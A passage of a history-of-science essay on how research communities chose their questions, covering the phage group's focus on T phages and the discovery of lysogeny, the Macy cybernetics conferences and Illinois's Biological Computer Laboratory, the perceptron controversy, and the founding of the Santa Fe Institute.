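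The group's methods also spread to other viruses. Caltech had begun studying animal viruses because a wealthy local man who had shingles offered it money to do so. Delbrück left the conference unimpressed by the animal and plant virologists, and suggested sending his colleague Renato Dulbecco on a tour of their laboratories. Dulbecco then tried counting animal viruses by the holes they make, as phage researchers did, and the method worked, although everybody else had told him it would not.

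### DNA and the group's dislike of chemistry

The most famous experiment with the T phages showed what their genes are made of. A phage is roughly half protein and half DNA, and in the 1940s most biologists expected genes to be protein. A. H. Doermann, another member of the group, had broken open infected bacteria at intervals and found no infectious phages for about the first twelve minutes. After that, their number rose in a straight line instead of repeatedly doubling. The phage apparently changed form as it entered the cell, and the cell then assembled new phages from parts, so some component of the original phage had to carry the instructions.

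In 1952 Hershey and Martha Chase labelled the phages' DNA with radioactive phosphorus and their protein with radioactive sulphur. They let the phages infect bacteria, then used a kitchen blender to shake off what was still stuck to the outside of the cells. Most of the protein had stayed outside as empty shells, while the DNA had gone in. Since the cells went on to produce complete new phages, protein included, Hershey and Chase had strong evidence that DNA carried the instructions. The weak point was that not all of the protein had stayed outside.

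Oswald Avery and his colleagues at the Rockefeller Institute had published better chemical evidence for the same conclusion in 1944. They found that DNA from one type of pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia, could permanently enable another type to make the first type's outer coat. Delbrück had known about the work since 1943, when Avery's brother, who was also at Vanderbilt, showed him a letter from Avery describing it.

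Hayes asks why the phage group did so little with the discovery until one of its own members reached the same conclusion by a less rigorous experiment. He finds some respectable reasons. The effect seemed to concern one property of one species, chemists thought DNA too monotonous to carry much information, and a trace of protein might have contaminated the samples. But Luria admitted that he and Delbrück had been "reacting negatively to biochemistry". In 1978 Delbrück partly defended this attitude. He had thought biochemists could go on for ever tracing how cells convert one small molecule into another without explaining how a gene copies itself. He conceded he may have been glib and arrogant about it.

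Cohen read the 1950 syllabus before publication and complained that it gave too little weight to biochemistry and so misjudged the state of the field. Delbrück reported the criticism in his foreword and rejected it, but directed readers to a review by Cohen. This neglect of biochemistry probably hurt biology less than it hurt the phage group, because outsiders kept working on the question. Rollin Hotchkiss, for example, spent the following years strengthening the proof that DNA and not protein changed Avery's bacteria.

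Standard procedures also hid the fact that ordinary daylight can revive phages and bacteria damaged by ultraviolet light. Delbrück, Luria and many others had irradiated phages and bacteria for years without noticing this, because they took care to work under the same light every time. Albert Kelner discovered the effect in bacteria and Dulbecco in phages, after each had left some dishes near a window and others farther away. Delbrück called this the principle of limited sloppiness, which made Kelner furious. Delbrück also thought that Luria had missed several discoveries by always doing things in exactly the same way. Researchers who followed the treaty likewise kept the viruses constant, so they could not find out how the choice of virus affected their results.

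### A virus that a bacterium inherits

Some phages do not kill their host straight away but lie dormant inside the bacterium, which passes them on to its descendants. Occasionally a descendant bursts and releases phages, which can kill other strains of bacteria but not their host's relatives. This condition is called lysogeny, from "lysis", the bursting of a cell. Jules Bordet and Oskar Bail described it almost simultaneously in the 1920s. Hershey and Dove, in *Introduction to Lambda*, use "temperate" for phages that can live this way and "virulent" for those that can reproduce only by destroying their host.

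The T phages are virulent. Bertani (2004), who took part in the later work, writes in his recollection, *Lysogeny at Mid-Twentieth Century*, that researchers could therefore learn nothing about lysogeny from them. He thinks that restricting material and techniques helps laboratories work together, but that too much restriction delays some discoveries. His description of the phages still seems to hold. When researchers recently reported that T1 can lie dormant, Jobling (2021) replied in *Lysogeny of Escherichia coli by the Obligately Lytic Bacteriophage T1* that the evidence was weak and pointed to contamination.

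The seven phages were also a poor sample of phages in general. The 1950 syllabus itself reports that a large proportion of the bacterial strains examined were lysogenic, and that these strains seemed to be the main reservoir of phages in nature.

Sceptics had reason to doubt, however. It was hard to be sure that a supposedly lysogenic culture contained no ordinary phages. A culture can also keep producing phages indefinitely without any dormant virus, for example if most of its cells are resistant and the phages multiply in the few sensitive mutants that keep appearing. To rule this out, somebody had to follow individual bacteria.

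### What Delbrück believed

In the usual story, Delbrück dismissed lysogeny and André Lwoff, of the Pasteur Institute in Paris, set out to prove him wrong. There is some support for the claim that Delbrück dismissed it. *The Contributions* (Loison, Gayon and Burian, 2017), a history of this research at the Pasteur, cites the historian Charles Galperin as finding that most microbiologists in the late 1940s denied that lysogeny existed, and that Delbrück agreed with them. This is a later historian's finding, not a statement by Delbrück. Disbelief was also his usual first response. According to Ellis, he also said "I don't believe it" about phage growth, shortly before asking to join the work.

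If he did deny it, he did not do so for long. In the syllabus he signed in March 1950, he and his co-authors accepted that "true" lysogenic strains exist and said that their viruses reproduce in a conspicuously different way from the T phages. That section may well have been written by one of the co-authors, Élie Wollman, who was visiting from Lwoff's laboratory and whose parents had spent years studying lysogeny. Luria also treated lysogeny as real in his essay in the same volume. Both texts cite experiments that Lwoff had published only a few months earlier.

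The second half of the story is less well supported. Lwoff himself resisted the suggestion that Delbrück's disbelief was a key reason he took up lysogeny. He gave three other reasons: he had finished his earlier research, his colleague Jacques Monod had written some reflections on lysogeny in 1945, and a 1948 meeting in Paris had alerted him to its importance.

### Nineteen generations and an ultraviolet lamp

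Lwoff also had an unfinished plan of Eugène Wollman's to follow. Eugène and his wife Elisabeth, the parents of Élie Wollman, had studied lysogeny at the Pasteur Institute between the wars. They had found that dissolving lysogenic bacteria with an enzyme released no phages, which suggested that the virus inside took some other form. During the German occupation Eugène lost his laboratory and took refuge in Lwoff's. Eugène planned to settle the question by watching single cells of *Bacillus megaterium*, a large bacterium. In December 1943 the French police arrested the couple at the institute on behalf of the Nazis, and both died in Auschwitz.

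Lwoff and his assistant Antoinette Gutmann did the experiment in autumn 1949. They put a single bacterium in a tiny drop of liquid and waited for it to divide. Then they moved one daughter to a fresh drop and kept the other for tests. They repeated this for 19 generations, checking that the liquid contained no free phages. The last bacteria could still produce phages.

Loison and colleagues explain why this ruled out the possibility that phages were merely clinging to the cells. Each division would have split the phages between two daughter cells, so the first bacterium would have needed 2¹⁹, or 524,288, phages to leave even one for every cell of the nineteenth generation. That is far more than a bacterium could carry, so the cells had to be inheriting the ability to make phages.

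Watching single cells also showed how phages got out. Occasionally a bacterium vanished in under a second and left behind an average of about 72 phages. Neighbouring cells often burst together, which suggested that something in their surroundings had triggered it. Lwoff went back to large cultures and spent a month with two new collaborators, Lou Siminovitch and Niels Kjelgaard, testing chemicals that had no effect. In 1950, partly out of frustration, he tried an ultraviolet lamp. According to *Lysogenic Induction*, a later review, the whole culture burst and released hundreds of phages per cell. Lwoff's group irradiated non-lysogenic bacteria as a control and concluded that the radiation activated the dormant phage rather than bursting the cells directly.

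### What followed

Researchers could now produce the effect at will. By 1953 Lwoff was describing the dormant phage, or prophage, as something that seemed to sit at a particular place on the bacterium's chromosome and behave like a bacterial gene. Work on the T phages turned out to help here, because Hershey and Chase had used them to show that DNA alone could carry a phage's heredity. That made it easier to believe that a dormant phage was viral DNA attached to bacterial DNA.

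François Jacob joined Lwoff's laboratory in September 1950 and wrote a doctoral thesis on lysogeny, in which a virus's genes remain in a bacterium as a prophage. These genes stay switched off until something such as ultraviolet light switches them on. Comparing the prophage with the enzymes Monod studied led to the operon model. Jacob probably could not have made that comparison using the T phages, which start multiplying as soon as they enter a bacterium.

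Delbrück's laboratory joined in within about a year. In 1951 he and Jean Weigle reported that ultraviolet light also activates lambda, a dormant phage in the K-12 strain of *E. coli*. Lederberg and Tatum had discovered bacterial recombination in this strain in 1946, so geneticists had been growing a lysogenic bacterium for years. Because they could cross K-12 bacteria, they could also study how a dormant phage is inherited. Part of the recovery came from Luria's laboratory in Indiana, where Giuseppe Bertani was working on lysogeny, according to the encyclopedia entry *Luria, Salvador Edward (Salvatore)*.

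### How much did the treaty cost?

Only five years passed between the treaty and Lwoff's experiments, and the treaty does not explain all of the delay. Many phage researchers had doubted lysogeny long before 1944, and the people with the best plan for studying it had been murdered. But the treaty made the phage group less likely to correct the mistake, because its members could do excellent work on T phages for years without meeting anything that a dormant virus would explain. Each member still chose their own experiments, but by agreeing to work on the same phages they had centralised part of the choice of questions.

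Lwoff had trained on single-celled animals, many of them parasites that change form during their lives, so a virus with a dormant stage did not seem strange to him. He was uneasy with statistics and preferred watching individual cells under a microscope, whereas Delbrück tested his students on arithmetic. Delbrück and Ellis had also studied phage growth in individual cells, but by counting the phages released, and a lysogenic bacterium can divide many times before it releases any.

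The two centres were also in close touch, which helps to explain why the gap closed so fast. Delbrück spoke about phages at the Paris meeting of 1948, and Élie Wollman was at Caltech while the crucial results were coming out of Paris. The Americans might have taken much longer to believe Lwoff if he had been a complete outsider, but he might never have done the experiments if he had been a full member of the phage group. He had met the group at Cold Spring Harbor in 1946 and came away enthusiastic, but he did not take the phage course, and when he began work on phages three years later he used Wollman's bacterium rather than strain B.

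## What happened to the research questions of cybernetics?

Cybernetics studies feedback, and its standard example is a thermostat. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off, which changes the temperature it measures next. In the 1940s a group of researchers, most of them in the United States, suspected that such loops also explain how a hand reaches a glass, and perhaps how a society holds together. The phage group had gained a lot by agreeing to study the same seven viruses. The cyberneticians had a common idea but no common object of study, and they were soon working on different questions.

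### Invitations from a medical charity

The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a New York charity that supported medical research, paid for the meetings that made cybernetics known. The first, in May 1942, was a small invitation-only gathering on hypnotism and conditioned reflexes. According to the American Society for Cybernetics' *The Coalescence of Cybernetics*, the guests were excited instead by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth's description of his work with the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow on goal-directed behaviour. The anthropologist Margaret Mead later said she had been too absorbed to notice that she had broken a tooth. Scientists distrusted talk of goals because a future state cannot cause a present action. In Rosenblueth's explanation, a system acts, registers the result and corrects its next action, so the cause lies in the immediate past.

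Mead, Rosenblueth and four others from that meeting joined the core group of the ten Macy conferences, which ran from 1946 to 1953. The psychiatrist Warren McCulloch chaired them, and Frank Fremont-Smith, who headed the foundation's medical office, arranged them. He first planned to invite biologists, physiologists and mathematicians, but added social scientists on the advice of the anthropologist Gregory Bateson. About twenty people came regularly, and more than forty others came as guests, most of them only once.

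The organisers influenced the agenda mainly by deciding who came and who spoke, but the regulars also helped decide who stayed. The American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary* of the conferences gives several examples. Bateson wanted the child psychiatrist Erik Erikson in the core group, but others kept him out because they found his approach too loose. Wolfgang Köhler, a founder of Gestalt psychology, presented his theory of perception in 1947. McCulloch and his collaborator Walter Pitts attacked it as theory without evidence, and Köhler's colleague Molly Harrower later resigned.

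Max Delbrück, the leader of the phage group, came to the 1948 meeting because the mathematician John von Neumann wanted a geneticist. Mead and Bateson had given the first day to language. Years later, Delbrück called the meeting "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane". He never returned, and the core group never got a geneticist.

The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy sorted the discussions at all ten conferences by topic. He assigned 17 of the roughly 54 discussions to the question of whether a logic machine is a good model of both the brain and the computer, which was the interest of the chairman, McCulloch. Another 11 were about human and social communication, and 7 were about analogies between organisms and machines, which was Wiener's interest. Only one dealt with how observers affect what they observe. McCulloch's subject evidently took up a large share of the discussions, although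 the categories are Dupuy's own. He was also writing about cybernetics as a forerunner of cognitive science, which would draw his attention to that subject.

Whitaker (2003), who compiled the society's history, argues in *The Macy Conferences* that the 1942 meeting had already fixed the agenda. He thinks the later conferences spread the idea of feedback to more people but added little to it except a name and some information theory. He is probably right about feedback. But the most discussed topic in Dupuy's count came from a paper that McCulloch and Pitts published in 1943, and neither Wiener nor von Neumann had attended the 1942 meeting. At the first conference, von Neumann explained digital computers and Wiener explained automatic control. The 1946 invitations therefore seem to have changed the agenda quite a lot.

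The fullest history of the conferences is *The Cybernetics Group* by Steve Heims (1991), a physicist who became a historian of science. Heims recalls that he first tried to review what each social scientist had contributed to their discipline. He could not make a coherent book of this, partly because much of the work did not convince him as science. He started again from the idea that elite groups' shared assumptions about what is valid and valuable set a field's priorities, including who gets funding and what gets published. Because he brought this idea to the conferences, his book illustrates it better than it tests it. He also concentrated on the social scientists and left out most of the engineers and biologists.

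The leading cyberneticians never agreed among themselves. At the first conference in 1946 they argued over whether the brain works digitally or with continuous quantities, and they were still arguing about it in 1950. Wiener and von Neumann stopped coming after that year. When the others asked McCulloch to summarise the consensus at the end of the conferences, he wrote that their most notable agreement was to have learned "to fight fair in our shirt sleeves".

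### Four ways out

In *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States*, Umpleby (2008) traces the questions of cybernetics into about four research traditions. The work of von Neumann and Alan Turing became computer science, AI and robotics. Wiener's became part of electrical engineering, where people design control systems for assembly lines and the like. Bateson and Mead took cybernetics into anthropology, psychology and family therapy. McCulloch's attempt to understand the mind through the nervous system became "second-order cybernetics", which treats the observer as part of the system under study.

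Stuart Umpleby has a stake in the history he describes. He took his doctorate at Illinois, where he belonged to the group around the Biological Computer Laboratory, the main home of second-order cybernetics, and he later became president of the American Society for Cybernetics. His scheme makes that society the heir of McCulloch, the Macy chairman. It has no separate place for neural networks, machines built from many simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells, although they descend at least as directly from McCulloch's paper with Pitts.

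Umpleby dates the break with AI to a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, after which, he says, people who wanted to understand the brain and people who wanted to write useful programs had little to do with each other. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, remembered a slower separation. He wrote that into the early 1960s everyone interested in mechanical accounts of the mind knew each other's work and went to the same conferences, and that the groups had separated only by about 1965. Newell's account fits the record better, because the US Navy's research office helped to organise large conferences on self-organising systems in 1959, 1960 and 1962 that drew people with many different approaches. Researchers took years to leave cybernetics, even though McCarthy's new name, "artificial intelligence", gave them a way to do so.

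### A laboratory with one main customer

Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian physicist who edited the Macy proceedings, opened the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois in January 1958. His staff and visitors worked on self-organisation, unusual kinds of logic, white blood cells and world population. They also built the Numarete, a machine that used a parallel network of light sensors and artificial neurons to count the objects placed in front of it.

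*A Brief History of the BCL* (Müller, 2000) lists 25 sponsored projects at the Biological Computer Laboratory. The air force paid for fifteen of them, and the navy and the army for one each. The air force's Office of Scientific Research funded eleven of the fifteen, so nearly half of the laboratory's projects depended on one set of officials. While those officials were generous, their money paid even for von Foerster's secretary, and he could ignore what the rest of the university thought worth studying.

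The Mansfield Amendment, attached to the Pentagon's budget for 1970, required the military to fund only research with direct military relevance. Umpleby describes it as an attempt to calm campuses during the Vietnam War. The laboratory had never produced anything the military used, so its basic research no longer qualified for military funding.

Müller adds a second cause in a later chapter, *The End of the Biological Computer Laboratory*. The air force closed the information sciences directorate of its research office, and the laboratory's two main supporters there, Harold Wooster and Rowena Swanson, lost their positions. In July 1970 von Foerster wrote to his colleague Gotthard Günther that he was in Washington nearly every other week looking for support. By August 1972 he had one employee left and was paying the running costs himself. In May 1973 the last government office that had not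 yet refused him turned him down. He retired in 1976 without a successor, and the university closed the laboratory.

The amendment applied only to military money, so it cannot explain why civilian agencies also said no. Von Foerster's group had proposed a kind of public database that ordinary people could question in plain language, and some of the referees' reports on the proposal survive. A specialist in perception doubted that the machines could cope with human perception. A computer expert wanted a different programming language, and a social scientist doubted that the project would benefit society. A fourth referee, who seemed to know the work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found the proposal "incredible" and rejected it outright.

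Some of these objections may have been right, but a proposal that crosses four disciplines has to satisfy four sets of experts. If each has a 70% chance of approving, and the funder requires all four to approve, the proposal has only a 24% chance of getting through. Under that rule, each added judge makes unusual work less likely to be funded, though more judges would help if one approval were enough.

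### A society that chose one branch

The Cold War led members of a Washington lunch club to found the American Society for Cybernetics in 1964. Soviet planners were funding cybernetics in the hope of using it to run their economy, and some American officials feared a "cybernetics gap". The society usually had fewer than 400 members. By the 1980s its active members were mostly interested in second-order cybernetics, and at a 1987 conference in St. Gallen, Switzerland, they decided to concentrate almost exclusively on it. Membership fell to about a hundred, which Umpleby attributes to that decision.

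Umpleby gives only round numbers, and a small society can lose members for other reasons. But he had supported the turn towards second-order cybernetics, so he has no obvious motive to exaggerate the losses it caused. The remaining members finally had the agreement that the Macy group lacked, mainly because the people who disagreed had left. Control engineers could go to the much larger engineering societies, so research on their questions continued almost unaffected.

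### What a single layer cannot do

Research on neural networks faced more difficulty. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a machine that learned to classify patterns. Its first version, the Mark 1, had a "retina" of 400 light-sensitive points. Fixed wires joined these points to 512 association units, each of which received signals from at most 40 points. The association units sent signals to eight output units through connections of adjustable strength, called weights. When the machine gave a wrong answer, a simple rule adjusted the weights. Rosenblatt showed that if some set of weights would let the machine do a task, this rule would find such a set after a finite number of corrections.

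For some tasks no such weights exist. One is exclusive-or, where an output unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, must fire only when exactly one input is 1. The unit fires if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t. When both inputs are 0, the sum is 0 and the unit must not fire, so t cannot be negative. When one input is 1, the unit must fire, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. But then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the unit also fires when both inputs are 1.

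Adding a unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. The extra unit fires only when both inputs are on, and it then subtracts 2 from the output unit's sum. With both input weights at 1 and the threshold at 0.5, the output unit now fires when exactly one input is on. Specialists knew this by 1961, but they lacked a reliable rule for training a network with more than one layer of adjustable weights.

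In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved much more general results about machines with one adjustable layer. They asked how many points of the retina an association unit must be connected to. Telling whether the number of active points is odd or even requires at least one unit connected to the entire retina. For telling whether a figure is in one piece, the number of points grows without limit as the retina gets larger, and it is already many hundreds on a retina of 100 by 100 points. In both cases the machine loses its main attraction, which was that it combined many small local observations.

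One of their proofs assumes that each association unit sees only a small circle. It uses four drawings that differ only at their left and right ends. The first is in two pieces. Changing either end alone joins them, but changing both leaves the drawing in pieces, the same pattern as in the exclusive-or problem. No unit sees both ends, so the effects of the two changes on the sum add up. For the machine to recognize the connected drawings, each change alone must push the sum over the threshold. Both together then push it further over, and the machine wrongly reports that the fourth drawing is connected.

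Minsky and Papert proved nothing comparable about networks with several adjustable layers. They offered only "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and called it an important research problem to confirm or reject this. Researchers rejected it in the 1980s, when they showed that such networks could be trained well with back-propagation, a method that works backwards from an error at the output to correct the weights in earlier layers. Today's leading AI systems are trained with it.

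Rosenblatt's colleague David Block answered Minsky and Papert's theorems in 1970. He pointed out that people also cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, and that Rosenblatt was trying to imitate human perception. Block also complained that Minsky and Papert had treated the simple perceptron as the final structure, when its inventors saw it as a first step. This second objection was stronger, because failing at a task that people cannot do either may be acceptable in a model of perception but is still a drawback in a useful machine.

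### Why American groups stopped

Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved for *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), and found that the two main American projects besides Rosenblatt's had largely moved to other work before the book appeared in 1969. This rules out the simplest version of the popular story that the book killed research on neural networks. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had largely moved to adaptive filters and antennas by the mid-1960s. The group at the nearby Stanford Research Institute left neural networks in about 1966 to work on a robot called Shakey, and hired one of Minsky's former students to teach them the programming language LISP.

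The book may have come too late, but Minsky had been making similar arguments in print and at conferences since around 1960, and researchers told Olazaran that these had an effect well before 1969.

Widrow gave a technical reason for leaving. His group "tried, and tried, and tried" to train several layers without success, while the same mathematics worked at once in antennas. Nils Nilsson and Charles Rosen of the other Stanford group also remembered being stuck on this problem, though Rosen added that their money was running out. All three were recalling this more than twenty years later. Still, Widrow thought Minsky and Papert's theorems irrelevant to his work, and by 1989 neural networks were back in fashion, so he could easily have blamed hostile critics or funders. His admission of failure is good evidence that the technical obstacle was real.

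The funding was lopsided. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the navy's research office, recalled that his office could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA backed the rival approach, symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Its money went mainly to MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon University, where researchers also had much better access to computers. Rosenblatt, who had been active in a peace movement and never got a security clearance, was already failing to win large grants well before 1969. Papert later wrote that he and Minsky were driven partly by seeing funding and energy "dissipated" on neural networks.

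Denicoff and Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the navy, both doubted that more money would have helped. Yovits thought a larger machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time. Both men were defending their own office's decisions, but they have a point about large machines. Researchers lacked a rule for training networks with several layers, and looking for one required mathematicians and some computer time more than a roomful of hardware. Small grants to several groups might have been enough to keep people looking.

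The Mansfield Amendment came too late to explain why the Stanford groups left. It may have hurt Rosenblatt, whose division head at Cornell said his grants had "melted like summer snow". Rosenblatt was still working on a perceptron that would see, hear and speak when he died in a boating accident in 1971.

Olazaran seems to give social causes more weight than his interviews justify. In a 1996 article in *Social Studies of Science*, he argues that people read *Perceptrons* as a verdict on all neural networks because symbolic AI was by then an established field with its own funding and authority. This convincingly explains how a theorem about single-layer networks became a judgement on multilayer ones. But he starts from the principle that technical superiority is a result of settling a controversy and never a cause, so he could hardly have concluded that the networks of 1965 simply did not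 work well enough, even though Widrow more or less told him so.

Technical failure probably explains why the first researchers left, but not why so few Americans replaced them. The concentration of money and computers on symbolic AI explains that better, and the book gave everyone a respectable reason to stay away. In 1976 Newell and Herbert Simon, two leaders of symbolic AI, counted "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" as evidence for their approach, but competitors were scarce partly because symbolic AI had succeeded in attracting money and students.

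### Who kept working

In the 1970s, a few competitors still worked on neural networks in the United States, including Stephen Grossberg, James Anderson and Leon Cooper. Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari worked in Japan. Europe was relatively stronger than it had been in the 1960s, with Teuvo Kohonen, Christoph von der Malsburg, David Willshaw, Igor Aleksander and Geoffrey Hinton among others. Olazaran calls them isolated individuals, too few to reopen the argument.

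Many of the researchers who kept working on neural networks had changed the question. They studied how a network can store associations, or how connections in the brain arrange themselves into maps, and published for psychologists and neuroscientists. Their continued work shows that the subject still had good problems. It does not show that the American engineers gave up too easily, because much of this work did not need a rule for training several layers.

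It also helped that other countries' funders did not simply copy ARPA. In his 1973 report on AI, for example, Lighthill treated computer models of the nervous system as one of the field's three main parts and advised that they stay close to psychology and neurobiology. That gave neural networks a place in British science when American funders had largely lost interest.

### Cybernetics without a centre

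British cyberneticians were even less centralised than the Americans. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist, built the homeostat, a machine that restored its own balance after a disturbance. Grey Walter, a brain researcher, made small wheeled robots that steered towards light. Stafford Beer applied cybernetics to management, and Gordon Pask built teaching machines. The sociologist Andrew Pickering writes in *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010) that the British cyberneticians worked mostly outside universities, in hospitals, companies and their own homes, and experimented with systems before fully understanding them.

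The British cyberneticians' independence let them build strange machines without first persuading a committee. It also meant they trained few students, and some of the group depended on the American centres for an audience. Ashby spoke at one Macy conference, in 1952, where Bigelow questioned whether the homeostat was useful for anything. Ashby moved to von Foerster's laboratory in 1961, and Pask was a regular visitor there. When that laboratory closed, the British also lost one of their main bases.

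Pickering clearly likes his subjects, and a sympathetic book about a few inventive people is weak evidence of how such freedom works out on average. *A Coming of (Information) Age Story* (2017), David Auerbach's review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, calls the book flawed but doesn't explain why.

### Failure or absorption?

American cybernetics had a centre, first in the Macy conferences and then in the Illinois laboratory, so it is hard to argue that it failed for lack of one. But the conferences trained nobody, and the laboratory depended on von Foerster. The biologist Humberto Maturana, who worked there, remembered him as the one person who understood everybody else's project. Ten years after the laboratory closed, a visitor found nobody at the university who remembered it. Umpleby reports that other American cybernetics programmes also usually ended when their founders retired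 or died.

Umpleby's own explanation is that "there was never agreement on fundamentals." Information theory developed alongside cybernetics, but the mathematician and engineer Claude Shannon gave it a narrower question. He set aside what messages mean and asked only how much uncertainty they remove. The result of a coin toss, for example, takes one bit to report. In a review that discusses Ronald Kline's history *The Cybernetics Moment*, Auerbach argues that information theory outlasted cybernetics mainly because this narrow question gave engineers equations they could use anywhere. In Kuhn's terms, Shannon supplied solvable puzzles rather than a point of view like Wiener's. His approach left out meaning, which several people at the Macy conferences wanted to keep in.

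Kline gives a simpler reason for the decline: the leading figures died, and younger researchers were less sympathetic. This fits the dates, but it doesn't explain why the younger researchers preferred other fields.

Many of the questions survived in other fields. Engineers took over feedback control so completely that few of them would think of it as cybernetics. Computer scientists took over automata, and after a long delay AI researchers returned to neural networks. A discipline could take over a question that suited its existing jobs and methods. Von Foerster's ideas about the observer, which his engineering colleagues had not accepted, later found readers in quite different professions, among family therapists, management consultants and the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann. Umpleby complains that complexity researchers at the Santa Fe Institute rarely cite cybernetics.

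Nobody took over the largest question, whether one language could describe control in cells, minds and governments. Mead said in the late 1960s that she and her colleagues had expected to go on to "real interdisciplinary research" in such a language, but "the whole thing fragmented" instead. No department had a reason to hire people to work on the question. The question may also have had no good answer. In 1950 the physiologist Ralph Gerard warned the Macy group that it was growing overconfident and that it shouldn't rely on mathematical models nobody could check by experiment.

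## Did the Santa Fe Institute widen the study of complexity?

In 1984 a group of scientists in New Mexico founded the Santa Fe Institute, a small private research centre that became the best-known home of complexity science. It was another attempt at the interdisciplinary research that Margaret Mead had hoped cybernetics would bring.

Warren Weaver, who ran the Rockefeller Foundation's biology programme, had already described the kind of problem the Santa Fe Institute wanted to study. In *Science and Complexity* (1948), he sorted problems by how many variables they involve and how closely those variables are connected. Problems of simplicity, such as predicting a planet's path around the sun, have only a few variables. Problems of disorganised complexity, such as the motion of molecules in a gas, have billions, but statistics can predict their average behaviour. Problems of organised complexity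 fall in between, with a moderate number of variables that affect each other so much that nobody can study them separately or average them away. In an example of Weaver's given by the Rockefeller Archive Center, one can take the spring out of a watch and study it alone, but not the heart out of a living animal. Weaver expected mixed teams of scientists with "huge computers" to make great progress on such problems within fifty years.

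In a public lecture, the computer scientist John Holland used New York as an example of a complex adaptive system, meaning one in which many agents follow simple if-then rules and change those rules as they learn (Santa Fe Institute, 1994). The city has only about a week's supply of food and nobody plans its deliveries, yet people can nearly always buy what they want.

### People before topics

George Cowan, a chemist who had worked on the atomic bomb, began weekly discussions with senior colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory in 1982. John German reports in *Conception to birth*, a history on the Santa Fe Institute's own website, that they agreed on a graduate university without departments but not on what it should study. The physicist Herbert Anderson suggested inviting the best people they could find and asking what interested them. "We were picking the people, not the topics,"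 Cowan wrote. About 60 people came to two workshops in the autumn of 1984. Murray Gell-Mann, a Nobel laureate in physics and the first chairman of the institute's board, writes in *Research and study at Santa Fe. The founding workshops* that these workshops made it clear that the institute's future lay in simplicity, complexity and adaptive systems.

This was nearly the opposite of Weaver's method of choosing between fields first. The Santa Fe Institute's president described the result as "a truly bottom-up culture". But the founders still chose whom to invite, mostly people they knew or had heard about from friends. Stephen Wolfram, in *My Part in an Origin Story*, remembers a couple of dozen men at the first workshop, most of them in their sixties. German reports that two trustees raised concerns about the membership at the first board meeting, in March 1985. Isadore Singer was uneasy about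 how many members came from Los Alamos. Jack Cowan, a mathematical biologist, questioned the large number of physical scientists and wanted more people from the liberal arts and humanities.

The institute tried to organise formal research networks on topics such as immunology, the structure of proteins and artificial intelligence, but none fully formed. Programmes did better when one person adopted them. Philip Anderson (1992), in *Complexity II*, lists several. Stuart Kauffman ran one on molecular evolution, Gell-Mann encouraged work on archaeology and linguistics, and Cowan started one on the survival of the planet's societies. Anderson, another Nobel laureate in physics who helped to run the institute's science board, thought its "secret weapon" was that more eminent scientists were more eager to talk to people in other fields. However, he could observe this only among people the institute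 had thought of inviting.

### The banker's question

Gell-Mann hoped for an endowment of $300 million, but in 1985 the institute's whole budget was $83,000. Its first large grants came through personal contacts. Cowan knew the head of research at the US Department of Energy from a White House advisory council, and this official arranged $250,000 a year for four years. Erich Bloch, the head of the National Science Foundation, was noncommittal until a dinner with some of the institute's supporters, where a former governor of New Mexico asked him how his agency could support anything new when experts reviewed proposals from their own fields. Bloch then matched the Department of Energy's grant. McCarthy had made much the same argument about peer review when he defended ARPA's support of early AI.

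John Reed of the bank Citicorp was looking for new ideas in economics. The bank had lost heavily on its investments in Latin America, and Reed wanted to know why its economists had not foreseen the losses. He spent a day at Santa Fe in August 1986 and paid for a two-week workshop the next year for ten economists and ten of the institute's scientists. He then committed $1 million over four years to an economics programme under W. Brian Arthur of Stanford University.

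By 1992 economics was the institute's best-known and best-funded programme. Reed's distrust of conventional economics also suited researchers who wanted to treat the economy as an evolving system. Neither German nor Anderson describes him as choosing the projects, which included a tournament between computer programs that bought and sold in simulated auctions. He seems to have influenced the institute mainly by making economics much larger than its other subjects. Economics could attract a sponsor who had lost money through its failures, an advantage that archaeology and linguistics lacked.

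The sociologist Fabrizio Li Vigni argues in *Hayek at the Santa Fe Institute* that the view of the economy in the institute's models also shaped how it was run, as an agile organisation in a competitive environment. He thinks its approach to fundraising tended to turn science into a commodity.

### Who was there already?

Several groups had been studying complex systems for years. In Brussels, the chemist Ilya Prigogine studied patterns that persist only while energy flows through them, such as the rolling currents in a heated liquid. He won a Nobel Prize for this work in 1977. Hermann Haken, a physicist in Stuttgart, started from the laser, in which huge numbers of atoms emit light in a coordinated way. Around 1970 he began to develop a general theory of such cooperation, which he called synergetics. Later in the 1970s, a group of students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, studied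 chaos, the unpredictable behaviour that simple, exact rules can produce. Three of them, Doyne Farmer, Norman Packard and James Crutchfield, joined the Santa Fe circle soon after the founding workshops.

Prigogine's ideas were less welcome. In a Times Higher Education review, *They think it's all over* (1996), Anderson denied that any of the institute's main concepts came from Prigogine and said that many of his own colleagues had serious reservations about Prigogine's work. He had given some of his own reasons in an earlier review there, *Whole truths false in part* (1995). For example, followers of the Brussels school compared patterns that form spontaneously in chemical mixtures with the way embryos take shape, but Anderson objected that genes strictly control the patterns in embryos. He may have been wrong about this, but he had considered Prigogine's work before rejecting it.

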